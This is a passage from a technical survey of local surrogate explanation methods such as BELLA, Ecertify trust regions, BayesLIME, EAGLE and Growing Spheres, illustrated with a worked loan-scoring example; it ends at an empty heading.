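How useful this is depends on the black box. The smooth loan model has no linear pieces, so a piecewise linear fit would put the breaks wherever they reduced the error most. Someone would still have to decide how many breaks to allow, and more breaks would shorten the piece around the applicant, so this decision would replace the choice of width. On the bank's decision tree, the slope is still zero, which is uninformative. On a deep network, the piece may be so small that its slope is exact but applies to hardly anyone else.

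An explanation can also include the neighbouring pieces. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* introduces PL-LIME, which describes each feature's local effect with a piecewise linear function anchored at the instance. For our applicant, such an explanation could show that the score rises slowly up to $32,000 and nine times as fast after that. This would be more useful than the slope of 0.1 alone to somebody planning to ask for a raise, though it is longer and harder to take in when there are twenty inputs.

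### Growing a neighbourhood of real records

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, look for a large neighbourhood where a linear model fits well, but they make no new queries. Their method uses a table of existing records, each with a black-box output or another numerical label, and chooses how many of the instance's nearest neighbours to include:

1. Standardise the numerical features and sort all records by their distance from the instance. The distance adds up the differences in the numerical, categorical and binary features.
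2. Start with the nearest 2n records, where n is the number of features, and add one record at a time.
3. For each neighbourhood, remove features that are nearly linear combinations of others, select among the rest with the lasso (a regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to zero), and refit the selected features by ordinary least squares.
4. Measure the fit and compute a lower confidence bound for it. Keep the neighbourhood with the highest bound.

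The measure of fit is ℜ = 1 − δ/μ, where δ is the mean squared error of the linear model and μ is the mean squared error when every prediction is compared with every record's output, not just its own record's. ℜ is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than random pairing. The method calculates the lower bound by adding tσ/√m to δ, where σ is the standard deviation of the squared errors, m is the number of records and t comes from the t-distribution. A larger neighbourhood therefore gets a higher bound than a smaller one with the same ℜ and spread of errors.

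Radulovic and colleagues try every neighbourhood size up to the whole dataset instead of stopping as soon as the bound falls, because ℜ can fall and then rise again as the neighbourhood grows. With 10,000 records and 23 features, this takes 9,955 fits for one explanation, but no queries if the model's outputs are already stored. The result is the same every time. In one of their examples, the model predicts 551, the linear equation gives 557, and the explanation applies to 476 other records.

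Their rule does not necessarily find the piece that contains the instance. Suppose the bank has one record for every $100 of income from $10,000 to $50,000, with scores from the ReLU network and the same noise as before. If we ignore neighbourhoods of only a few records, where ℜ is erratic, we can expect these values:

| Incomes included | ℜ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| $28,000–$32,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
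| $25,000–$35,000 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| $20,000–$40,000 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| $10,000–$50,000 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

The line fits best in absolute terms over the narrowest range, where its only errors are noise. But the score barely changes there, so even random pairing does fairly well and ℜ is low. Over the full range the errors are much larger, but the score varies more still. The rule would therefore choose the whole dataset and report a slope more than four times the applicant's own. (The non-linearity measure has the same weakness.)

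If the outputs were exact, the rule would instead keep the smallest neighbourhood and never extend it to the kink. The nearest records would lie on a straight line, so the lower bound would already be 1 for that neighbourhood, and the published search switches neighbourhoods only when the bound is strictly higher.

A slope of 0.44 is not an error if the aim is an explanation that covers many applicants, and Radulovic and colleagues say they want generality as well as accuracy. They report that BELLA beats LIME, SHAP and MAPLE (which uses a random forest to weight the training records) on nearly all of their criteria, one of which is generality, across a dozen datasets. BELLA would be less useful to someone who wants to know how the black box responds near one unusual applicant, because the nearest 2n records may be far away.

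### How far a given explanation holds

The method in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* looks for the largest box, centred on the instance, in which the fidelity of an existing explanation is at least θ everywhere. The fidelity at a point x is 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|, where f is the black-box model and g is the surrogate. With θ = 0.75, the surrogate's output may differ from the model's by up to 0.25. The box's size is its half-width w, the distance from the instance to each side.

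A wide trust region is evidence that an explanation describes the instance well only if the threshold is strict. We can see this by comparing two linear explanations of the ReLU network's score for our applicant, leaving out the noise. One has the correct slope of 0.1. The other is fitted to all queries within $10,000. It has a slope of 0.38 and gives the applicant a score of 0.164 instead of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.75, the correct line's trust region extends $8,250 either way, and the fitted line's extends $15,200. At 0.95, the correct line's trust region extends $3,250, while the fitted line has none because it fails at the instance itself.

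The same thing happens in the paper's experiments with LIME and SHAP. SHAP usually matches the black box exactly at the instance, but LIME's trust regions were typically much wider. For one applicant in HELOC, FICO's home-equity dataset, LIME had a fidelity of only 0.87 at the instance, which still passed the threshold of 0.75. For another applicant, LIME failed the threshold at the instance, while SHAP had a trust region.

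The certification algorithm, Ecertify, searches over box sizes. If a box passes, it tries one twice as wide or, if an upper limit is known, one halfway to that limit. If a box fails, it tries one halfway between that box and the largest one that has passed. With the correct slope, a threshold of 0.75 and a first half-width of $4,000, the search would try $4,000, $8,000, $16,000, $12,000, $10,000, $9,000, $8,500 and $8,250 if it judged every box correctly. When it tests a larger box, it queries only the part outside the boxes that have already passed.

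To judge a box, Ecertify looks for a point where the fidelity falls below θ. It has a budget of Q queries per box and three ways to spend them:

- The uniform strategy queries Q random points in the region.
- The uniform incremental strategy picks random centres and queries points scattered closely around them. It repeats this with more centres and fewer queries around each.
- The adaptive incremental strategy also starts from random centres, but after each round it keeps only the half with the lowest fidelity nearby and queries more densely around those.

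For Q = 1,000, one pass of the adaptive strategy can start with one query around each of 16 centres. Because the aim is to find a failure, after each round it keeps the half of the centres where the explanation does worst. It makes three queries around each of the remaining eight, then six around each of the remaining four and twelve around each of the last two. The strategy helps when fidelity declines gradually towards the failing region. If a small failing pocket lies in an area of high fidelity, low fidelity elsewhere can only lead the search away from it.

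### What the guarantee covers

A failed box is certain to be too large if the outputs are exact, because the algorithm has found a point that breaks the threshold. A passed box might contain one that it missed. For the uniform strategy, the paper proves that the lowest fidelity found in a region exceeds the true minimum over the box by at most ε, with probability at least

1 − exp(−Q·F(m + ε)),

where m is the true minimum and F(m + ε) is the share of the region with fidelity no higher than m + ε. If that share is 1 per cent, 300 queries leave at most a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If it is 0.01 per cent, the same assurance takes about 30,000 queries. The bounds for the other two strategies have the same form, but the share is measured around the centres, so a centre near a failure helps a great deal.

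F and m are unknown, so the paper estimates F from the fidelities already sampled and replaces m with either the lowest value found or the threshold. This is reasonable in practice, but a pocket that the queries missed will also be missing from the estimate of F. The certificate therefore indicates how likely the queries are to miss a failure of a certain size, which is weaker than a formal proof that covers every point in the box.

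In the main experiments, the search tried ten boxes with up to 10,000 queries each, so one certificate could use 100,000 queries. In the synthetic test, the black box near the instance was the sum of d inputs, and the explanation was 0.75 times that sum. With θ = 0.75, the correct half-width is 1/d. The table compares the results at the largest budget with those of a general-purpose optimiser that searches for the worst point without gradients.

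| Inputs | Correct w | Uniform | Adaptive | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.4 s) | 0.1 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (15 s) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 (0.6 s) | 0.01 (0.5 s) | 0.009 (56 s) |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 (0.6 s) | 0.0009 (5 s) | 0.001 (289 s) |

All three are accurate at this budget, and the sampling strategies are much faster. But these times were measured on a black box that takes almost no time to query. For a bank that pays for each query, the number of queries matters more than the running time.

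On real data, the paper finds that the uniform strategy is probably best for HELOC (23 features) and Arrhythmia (195 features), the uniform incremental strategy for small images of roughly 1,000 pixels, and the adaptive strategy for ImageNet photographs with over 40,000 dimensions. Adaptive placement therefore seems worthwhile only when the space is too large for random queries to cover.

A certificate can save queries if the bank reuses the explanation for other applicants in the box. A certificate with ten boxes of 1,000 queries each can add 10,000 queries to LIME's usual 5,000, so at worst each certified explanation has to serve three applicants to break even. On HELOC, the paper's method reportedly needed fewer than 20 per cent of the queries that separate LIME explanations would take. However, an applicant counted as covered if the 60 per cent of features that LIME ranked highest lay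 within the box. The guarantee does not extend to applicants whose other features lie outside it, although most of the covered applicants met the threshold in the paper's tests.

Explanations also resembled each other more inside a trust region than outside it. For 22 certified HELOC explanations, the five most important features overlapped by 0.85 on average with those of explanations inside the box and by 0.77 with those of random applicants outside it. Any box centred on the instance should show some difference, because random applicants outside it tend to be less similar to the instance.

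### Many inputs and what smoothness buys

Certificates require many queries when there are many inputs, because the region where an explanation fails can be a tiny share of the box's volume. Suppose the explanation fails only in one corner that spans a fifth of the range of each input. With one input, that corner takes up 20 per cent of the box, and about 15 random queries find it with 95 per cent probability. With five inputs it takes about 9,400 queries, and with ten about 29 million.

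The paper's synthetic test has this kind of geometry, since the explanation fails first at two opposite corners. With 100 inputs, in a box twice the correct size, the explanation fails only where the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, but for a random point the sum is typically about 0.12. The chance that a uniform query finds a failure is less than one in a trillion. Yet with only ten queries per box, the uniform strategy returned a half-width of 0.012, close to the correct 0.01. The queries alone can hardly explain this result, so the sizes at which the search started, or some other setting, probably contributed. The optimiser returned 0.05 with ten queries, which is closer to what one would expect from so few.

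Smoothness reduces the cost. Suppose the black box's output changes by at most l per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity, and the surrogate is linear with coefficients α and exact at the instance. The gap between them then grows by at most l + ‖α‖ per unit of distance, where ‖α‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. Without any queries, the explanation must therefore hold within a distance of

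(1 − θ)/(l + ‖α‖).

For the ReLU network, l is 0.9 and the correct slope is 0.1, so with θ = 0.75 the formula gives a distance of 0.25 units, or $5,000, which is 61 per cent of the true $8,250. In the synthetic test, the same formula guarantees a half-width of 1/(7d), which is a seventh of the correct one for any number of inputs. The guarantee is certain rather than probable, provided that l is correct. Estimating l from queries would not be safe, because the black box may be steepest between the queried points. The formula can't guarantee a starting distance for decision trees, because their outputs jump.

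If the model's steepness is limited, a finite number of queries can also give a guarantee that holds with certainty for a larger box, because the limit rules out failures between neighbouring points. However, the number of queries still grows exponentially with the number of features. If the limit requires ten points along each feature, one feature takes 10 queries and the 23 features of HELOC take 10²³.

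The paper notes that knowing a black box is piecewise linear may not speed up certification in general. An exception is when fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's coefficients align with those of the local piece. Each piece then has a single fidelity, so with p pieces the search can stop once it has found p different values and all of them pass. This could work for a model with a few pieces but is unrealistic for a deep network.

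The number of queries needed is a particular problem for outsiders who do not trust the explanations they receive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor, or a group of users, who can query a provider for decisions and their local explanations, pool the results and check them for consistency. They prove lower and upper bounds on the number of queries the auditor needs. Part of the difficulty is that another applicant's decision can contradict an explanation only if that applicant falls within the trust region, where the explanation is supposed to hold. If each region covers 80 per cent of the range of each of 20 inputs, only about one random applicant in 87 falls within a given region.

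## Choosing the next query by the surrogate's uncertainty

LIME reports a coefficient for each feature but doesn't estimate how much that coefficient would change with more queries. For linear models, statisticians have long calculated a range for each coefficient and taken further measurements where they would narrow that range most. BayesLIME and EAGLE apply this idea to LIME's surrogate. Both methods choose which perturbations to query, but the user must still choose the kernel width.

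### A linear surrogate with error bars

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, model the black box's output at a perturbation z as

f(z) = φᵀz + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z)).

Here z lists the perturbation's feature values, φ lists the explanation's feature weights, and φᵀz is the weighted sum. The gap between the surrogate and the black box, ε, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z), where π(z) is LIME's kernel weight, so the model allows for larger gaps far from the instance.

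Before any queries, the weights have the prior N(0, σ²I), where I is the identity matrix, so each weight has mean zero and variance σ². Since σ² is unknown, it also has a prior, a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution with parameters so small that this prior has almost no influence.

After N queries, let Z be the matrix whose rows are the perturbations, Y the list of outputs, and W the diagonal matrix of kernel weights. For a given σ², the updated (posterior) distribution of φ is normal with mean φ̂ and covariance σ²V, where

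V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀWY.

The estimate of σ² is essentially

s² = [(Y − Zφ̂)ᵀW(Y − Zφ̂) + φ̂ᵀφ̂]/N,

which is the average weighted squared gap plus a small term from the prior. The square root of s² times a diagonal entry of V gives the uncertainty of one feature weight. From it Slack and colleagues compute a 95 per cent credible interval, a range that contains the weight with 95 per cent probability if the model is right. They call the method BayesLIME, which is different from BayLIME, and treat SHAP in the same way to get BayesSHAP.

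The mean φ̂ is exactly LIME's explanation with a ridge penalty of 1, so BayesLIME also has LIME's problems with narrow kernels. For the loan applicant on $30,000, 5,000 draws with a kernel width of $1,000 gave a slope of 0.054 instead of 0.141. The formulas above give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.052 to 0.056. The interval is so narrow because s² averages over all 5,000 draws, most of which have almost no weight.

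Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the estimate from 10,000. Across two tabular datasets and eleven image classes, the intervals contained that estimate 91 to 97 per cent of the time for BayesLIME and 88 to 98 per cent for BayesSHAP. They are therefore a good guide to what a longer run of the same method would return, though the check cannot detect an error that the longer run shares.

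### How many perturbations are enough

The same formulas predict the number of queries needed for a chosen precision. Suppose that features are on or off with equal probability, as when LIME keeps or replaces the segments of an image. Each diagonal entry of V is then about 4/(π̄N), where π̄ is the average kernel weight. The user queries a small pilot batch of S perturbations, computes s² and π̄ from it, and chooses a half-width r for the interval. The number of further perturbations needed is

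G = 4c²s²/(π̄r²) − S,

where c is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With S = 200, s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.64 and r = 0.01, G is about 2,200. Halving r quadruples the total from 2,400 to 9,600. Slack and colleagues describe r as the width of the interval, but their formula sets it equal to 1.96 standard deviations, which is the distance from the estimate to one end.

They tested the formula on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, with a pilot batch of 200. The predicted number of queries ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and up to 20,000 at tighter ones, and the intervals were close to the requested size. This variation between images of one digit is a good argument against a fixed default such as LIME's 5,000. But G only predicts how many queries it takes for the coefficients to settle. A poor linear fit makes s² larger, which raises G even though the extra queries won't improve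 the fit.

### Focused sampling

To reduce the number of queries, Slack and colleagues choose perturbations at which the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. The variance of that prediction at a candidate z is

(zᵀVz + 1) · s² · N/(N − 2).

The term zᵀVz comes from uncertainty about the feature weights, and the 1 comes from the gap ε. The algorithm, which they call focused sampling, works as follows:

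1. Query a small random batch and fit the surrogate.
2. Draw a pool of candidate perturbations and compute the predictive variance of each, without querying the black box.
3. Select a batch from the pool at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(variance/τ). A low value of τ, the temperature, favours the most uncertain candidates more strongly.
4. Query the batch, refit the surrogate to all the outputs so far, and return to step 2 until the intervals are narrow enough or the budget runs out.

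They compared this with random sampling on 100 photographs of French bulldogs classified by VGG16, using 20 segments per image and batches of 50. The surrogate's probability density at a gap of exactly zero levelled off within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling and after more than 1,000 with random sampling. The distance from a reference explanation based on 10,000 random perturbations, summed over the features, fell to 0.1 after 300 queries with focused sampling, while random sampling needed at least 450.

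The density depends on s², which can fall simply because the selected perturbations have small kernel weights, so the distance from the reference is the more convincing measure. It implies a saving of about a third. It also served as a check for bias, and it fell to about 0.06 after 1,000 queries.

With focused sampling, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53 per cent more stable than LIME and SHAP when the instance changed slightly, though BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on the German credit data. The improvement must come from the choice of perturbations, because the Bayesian formulas give the same coefficients as LIME on the same queries. In a user study, 31 people tried to identify digits whose most important parts were hidden. Their guesses were wrong 30.7 per cent of the time when BayesLIME identified those parts and 25.7 per cent when LIME did. However, the study also selected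 each method's explanation from several generated with different numbers of perturbations, using a different quality score for each method, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of focused sampling.

### Distance matters and steepness does not

Querying where the surrogate is most uncertain doesn't mean querying where the black box changes fastest, as a small example shows. We take the applicant on $30,000 and add a second feature, years in the current job, which the black box ignores. We measure both features as changes from the values on the applicant's form, with income (z₁) in units of $20,000 and job tenure (z₂) in units of five years.

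Suppose we have queried three perturbations: income one unit higher, income one unit lower, and tenure one unit longer. LIME's default kernel width for two features is 1.06, which gives each of them a weight of exp(−1/2.25) = 0.64. The matrix ZᵀWZ + I is diagonal, with entries 1 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.28 for income and 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 for tenure. Inverting them gives V, and for any candidate

zᵀVz = 0.44z₁² + 0.61z₂².

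| Candidate | Steepness of the score there | zᵀVz |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| $40,000 more income | 0.00 | 1.75 |
| 5 more years in the job | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 10 more years in the job | 0.14 | 2.44 |
| 20 more years in the job | 0.14 | 9.75 |

The surrogate's uncertainty is highest for 20 more years in the job, which would not change the score, and lowest for the $10,000 raise, which takes the applicant to the steepest point of the curve. The outputs do not appear in V and affect the predictive variance only through s², which is the same for every candidate. If all the output changes were ten times as large, s² would be a hundred times as large and the ranking would stay the same, although the random selection in step 3 would concentrate more on the top candidates.

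This is sensible if the black box is linear, because two exact queries determine a straight line however steep it is. Extra queries are useful where the steepness changes, but a linear surrogate is equally steep everywhere. A steepness-driven design instead compares outputs at neighbouring points and adds queries where they differ most, so it would query the $10,000 raise early.

A linear surrogate also favours long steps, since doubling the distance quadruples zᵀVz. The textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* notes that the optimal design for learning regression coefficients places the inputs at the corners of the region. This placement is often a drawback for a local explanation.

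Focused sampling has no term that discourages distant queries. A candidate's score depends on the kernel weights of past queries, through V, but not on the candidate's own weight, so only the candidate pool limits how far the next query can be from the input being explained. For images this limit is tight, because a perturbation can at most replace every segment. With 20 segments and a large random pilot batch, the published equations, which have no intercept, give the highest variance to candidates that keep about half the segments, as a typical random draw does. For numerical features, a pool drawn from the range of the training data can contain much more distant candidates.

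### EAGLE and the locality weight

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, criticise focused sampling for this omission. Their method, EAGLE, uses the same surrogate but chooses the perturbation with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the expected reduction in the entropy of the feature weights. For a normal distribution, entropy depends on the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix. A query at z changes V⁻¹ to V⁻¹ + π(z)zzᵀ, which multiplies its determinant by 1 + π(z)zᵀVz. The information gain is therefore

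½ log(1 + π(z)·zᵀVz),

and the best candidate is the one with the largest π(z)·zᵀVz. Under the model, the gap ε is larger at distant points, so a query there reveals less about the weights.

For the five candidates, the criterion gives:

| Candidate | Kernel weight π | π·zᵀVz |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| $40,000 more income | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 5 more years in the job | 0.64 | 0.39 |
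| 10 more years in the job | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 20 more years in the job | 0.0008 | 0.01 |

The weight rules out the 20-year step, but EAGLE would still choose the 10-year step, and the $10,000 raise ranks next to last. In any one direction, the product is largest at √2 times the kernel width. Chugh and colleagues use LIME's default width of 0.75√d for d features, so this distance is about 1.06√d. An ordinary draw lies roughly that far from the instance if each feature varies by one standard deviation. The criterion therefore prevents extreme steps, but its explanations are only as local as the kernel, and users who want more local explanations have to narrow the kernel.

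Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, enforce locality more strongly. Their method, UnRAvEL, replaces the linear surrogate with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve whose uncertainty grows with distance from the points already queried. On a one-dimensional test function, choosing the most uncertain point each time spread the queries over the whole interval instead of keeping them near the instance. They therefore choose the x that maximises

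σ_n(x) − ‖x − x0 − σ̄e/log n‖,

where σ_n(x) is the surrogate's standard deviation after n queries, σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the features, and e is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The penalty pulls each query towards a random point near the instance, and that point tends to move closer as n grows. By the twentieth query in their example, the samples coincided with the instance. For a deterministic black box, repeated queries there return nothing new, and Chugh and colleagues object that such clustering biases the sample.

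For fixed settings, the uncertainty of a Gaussian process also depends only on where the queries lie. But its length scales, which determine how quickly the curve can vary along each feature, are estimated from the outputs. UnRAvEL can therefore adjust its queries when it learns that income matters more than job tenure, which a linear surrogate with a fixed prior cannot do.

### What EAGLE guarantees

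EAGLE starts with 10 random perturbations, then repeatedly draws 1,000 candidates and queries the ten with the highest scores, up to 500 queries. The scores don't depend on the black box's outputs, and the proof relies on this. One could therefore select all 500 perturbations before making any queries. EAGLE would usually be called a random design that filters its draws by position, rather than an adaptive design, and it cannot target a kink or a decision boundary. Chugh and colleagues show it covering both sides of a boundary in a two-dimensional example, but this can only result from spreading the queries out.

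Selecting the top ten at once can also pick several near-copies of one useful perturbation, because the scores do not change within a batch. Focused sampling's random selection makes this less likely.

Chugh and colleagues prove two results, assuming that every perturbation has length at most 1. The first is that the sum of π(z)·zᵀVz over t queries is at most 2d·log(1 + t/d), so later queries add less and less information. The second assumes that the black box is truly linear with weights φ* plus normal noise of standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated weights are within a distance ν of φ* once

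t ≥ (1/κ)·[(β + ‖φ*‖)²/ν² − 1], where β = σ√(d + 2√(d·log(1/δ)) + 2log(1/δ)).

The number κ measures how evenly the queries cover all directions. It must be small enough that the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of π(z)zzᵀ is at least κt.

They conclude that the required number of queries grows linearly with the number of features, d. This holds only if κ stays fixed as d grows, but the eigenvalues add up to at most t, so the smallest is at most t/d and κ is at most 1/d. With σ = 0.1, ‖φ*‖ = 0.5, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the best possible κ gives about 2,600 queries for 20 features and about 7,000 for 40. For large d, the requirement grows with the square of d.

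Neither proof uses EAGLE's rule for picking perturbations. Random draws that covered the directions equally well would have the same guarantee, so the case for EAGLE over random sampling has to come from the experiments.

### What the experiments measure

Chugh and colleagues compared EAGLE with eight methods: LIME, GLIME, BayLIME, BayesLIME, UnRAvEL, DLIME (which clusters the training data instead of drawing at random), US-LIME (which gives priority to perturbations near the decision boundary) and Tilia (which fits a small decision tree as the surrogate). The black boxes were random forests on four tabular datasets and neural networks on two image datasets. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the sets of five most important features found in repeated runs, for 50 instances per dataset.

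| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 (Tilia) |
| German credit | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 (Tilia) |
| Adult | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 (Tilia) |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.65 (BayLIME) |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.75 (US-LIME) |
| ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 (GLIME) |

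EAGLE was the most stable method on four datasets and the second most stable on the other two. BayesLIME was no more stable than LIME on the tabular data, which is hard to reconcile with the 53 per cent improvement that Slack and colleagues report. But they measured stability by comparing explanations of neighbouring instances, not repeated runs on one instance.

The results for UnRAvEL conflict more directly. On Adult, Chugh and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.28 for UnRAvEL and 0.67 for LIME. Saini and Prasad found the reverse, with a similarity of 0.71 for UnRAvEL (converted from a Jaccard distance of 0.29) and 0.48 for LIME. Stability rankings from a single set-up therefore deserve little trust. Saini and Prasad explained a support vector classifier with 100 queries, whereas Chugh and colleagues explained a random forest with 500, and it is hard to tell which difference matters.

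EAGLE's query savings over BayesLIME depend on the measure. Chugh and colleagues use D-efficiency, (|V₀|/|V_t|)^(1/d), which rises as the uncertainty about all the weights shrinks from its starting value V₀. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to match BayesLIME's D-efficiency at 500, a saving of 22 to 38 per cent. But EAGLE maximises almost exactly this quantity, which can be computed without querying the black box. Better evidence comes from a measure of how consistently repeated runs rank the features and assign their signs, on which EAGLE saved 52 to 88 per cent.

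EAGLE's credible intervals were also narrower than BayesLIME's, but Chugh and colleagues did not test how often the intervals contained the right value. They also do not report R² or any other measure of the gap between surrogate and black box. Their results show that EAGLE returns more repeatable explanations, but not whether those explanations are more faithful.

Selecting queries takes time. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 queries took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME, 102 with UnRAvEL and 0.11 with LIME. When the black box is as fast as a random forest, running LIME with many more perturbations takes less time than selecting queries by uncertainty.

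### The error of assuming a straight line

The main objection to these methods is that a linear model's uncertainty does not include the error from assuming linearity. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, an early work on choosing measurements by information gain, acknowledged that its criteria assume the right model is among those considered, an assumption that "may prove to be their main weakness".

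For example, a line fitted to the ReLU network with a kink at $32,000, within $10,000 of the applicant, had a slope of 0.38 instead of 0.10. With 5,000 equally weighted queries, the slope's 95 per cent interval would extend only about 0.005 either way.

Slack and colleagues partly address this by reporting the size of the gap ε separately from the uncertainty of the weights. They prove that as the number of queries grows, the uncertainty of the weights goes to zero, but the uncertainty of ε converges to the error of the linear fit. For the ReLU network, the standard deviation of ε would settle near 0.055, more than five times the random noise in the outputs. A user who looks at both figures would have a warning that a straight line does not describe this neighbourhood well, but no indication of which coefficients are wrong or by how much.

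In a test with few queries, non-linearity did widen the intervals on the weights themselves. Slack and colleagues tested a linear and a curved function with 25 and 250 perturbations, running LIME 1,000 times and BayesLIME once in each case. BayesLIME's intervals were widest for the curved function with 25 perturbations, where LIME's results also varied most. On another function, made of four linear pieces, explanations with narrower intervals tended to be closer to the true coefficients. A wide interval is therefore a useful warning, but a narrow one may only mean that there were many queries.

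Choosing queries by uncertainty can also hide the surrogate's misfit. On the smooth loan model, a line fitted to evenly spaced incomes within $10,000 of the applicant's has a slope of 0.37. If we instead put half the queries at $20,000 and half at $40,000, the optimal design for a straight line, the slope is 0.50. With the same number of queries, this second design reduces the effect of random noise on the slope by 42 per cent, but the slope is further from the true value of 0.141. Because a line can pass exactly through two points, the estimated gap ε would show no misfit. One query at the applicant's income would reveal it, since the line predicts a score of 0.25 there and the black box returns 0.018.

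If this effect had been large, the bias check by Slack and colleagues would have shown random and focused sampling settling on noticeably different explanations. The effect was evidently small on the bulldog photographs. That is reassuring for on-or-off segments, where focused sampling cannot move far from a typical random draw, but less so for numerical features with a wide pool. Slack and colleagues concede that their framework may fail to capture a highly non-linear decision surface.

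A more direct remedy is to include the misfit in the selection rule. *Active Learning for Function Approximation* proposes choosing the next sample by bias as well as variance, unlike earlier criteria that used variance alone. Neither BayesLIME nor EAGLE accounts for bias this way. UnRAvEL uses a Gaussian process, which can follow a curve, and Saini and Prasad argue that a linear surrogate is too rigid to guide sampling well. But one of their two ways of computing feature importance fits a sparse linear model to the selected points, so it assumes linearity again at the last step.

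Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, extend the objection beyond linear surrogates. They argue that existing uncertainty estimates, including those of Slack and colleagues, describe only how well the explanation method has been fitted. In their example, two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels receive the same prediction. Because the decision boundary between the predicted classes is jagged, cholesterol is the top feature for one patient and sodium for the other, though both explanations could have narrow intervals.

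GPEC fits a Gaussian process to the explanations of many instances and treats two instances as less similar when the model's decision boundary near them is more complex. Its uncertainty for an explanation combines this complexity with the fitting error, which can come from BayesLIME's estimate. GPEC does not choose queries for the original explanation, and it measures the shape of the boundary rather than how well a linear surrogate fits. If the loan score were an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of income and job tenure, the boundary would be straight and would add little uncertainty, but a linear surrogate would fit the applicant's neighbourhood badly.

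## Sampling around the decision boundary

If the bank's system returned only "approve" or "reject", every perturbation of less than $10,000 to the applicant's $30,000 income would give a rejection. A surrogate fitted to those outputs would have a slope of zero, however many queries it used. The decision changes only at $40,000, where the score passes 0.5. That income lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the black box switches from one class to another.

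*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) proposes fitting the surrogate around the nearest part of the decision boundary instead of around the instance. Samples around the instance may all belong to one class, which leaves the surrogate nothing to separate. Sampling across the whole dataset, as LIME does, finds both classes, but the surrogate then tends to capture the overall trend rather than the boundary near the instance. The paper's example is a random forest trained on "half-moons", two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. LIME's surrogates for three scattered instances had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each instance.

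### Growing spheres

To find the boundary they use the first half of Growing Spheres, an algorithm that Laugel, Lesot and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017). Its original purpose was to find the smallest change that alters a prediction. It needs no training data. The full method goes as follows:

1. Draw points evenly from a ball around the instance and query the black box on them.
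2. If any point falls into another class, halve the radius and draw again, until every point in the ball has the instance's class.
3. Draw points from the layer just outside the ball, then from the next layer out, and so on.
4. Stop at the first layer that contains a point of another class. If there are several, keep the one closest to the instance.
5. Draw new points evenly from a ball around that boundary point, query them and fit the surrogate to the outputs.

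With a first radius of $1,000, the search for our applicant passes through ten bands of rejections and finds an approval just above $40,000. For an applicant on $39,900, the first ball may already contain approvals. If so, the search shrinks the ball to a radius of about $60 before growing outwards.

The search can take many queries. In an experiment on news articles with 58 features, the 2017 paper used a first radius of 0.001 and 10,000 points per layer. At those settings, reaching a boundary 0.1 away would take about a million queries. RbX uses bisection to find boundary points with far fewer queries, but it needs existing records on the other side of the boundary to search toward.

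Random points also rarely lie in the right direction when there are many inputs. With 20 inputs and a flat boundary, a random point at 1.1 times the boundary's distance has less than a one in 100 million chance of lying beyond it. At twice the distance, the chance is about 1 per cent. Laugel and colleagues state that suitable settings guarantee finding one of the closest boundary points, but in practice the search may stop some way past it. This matters little if the boundary is flat, because it faces the same way everywhere, but a curved boundary may face a different way at the point the search finds than at the closest point.

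### The same curve from two centres

The choice of centre has a large effect on the loan model. Suppose the system does return scores, and we fit one line to queries within $1,000 of the applicant's income and another to queries within $1,000 of the boundary.

| | Line fitted around $30,000 | Line fitted around $40,000 | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per $20,000 | 0.14 | 1.98 | varies |
| Gain from $200 more | 0.0014 | 0.0198 | 0.0015 |
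| Raise needed to reach 0.5 | $67,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Score at $30,000 | 0.018 | −0.49 | 0.018 |

The first line fits the applicant's current position almost perfectly but is badly wrong about the raise they need. The second gives the right raise, but it overstates the effect of $200 by a factor of more than 13 and gives the applicant an impossible score.

If the surrogate learns from decisions instead of scores, the size of its slope means little, and only the relative sizes of its coefficients are informative. With approvals coded as 1 and rejections as 0, a line fitted within a radius r of the boundary has a slope of 3/(4r). For the same black box, that slope is 15 at a radius of $1,000 and 7.5 at $2,000.

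The radius also matters for scores. Burger's instances all lay almost exactly on a boundary, but his samples spread so widely that the surrogates still fitted poorly near them.

### The comparison with LIME

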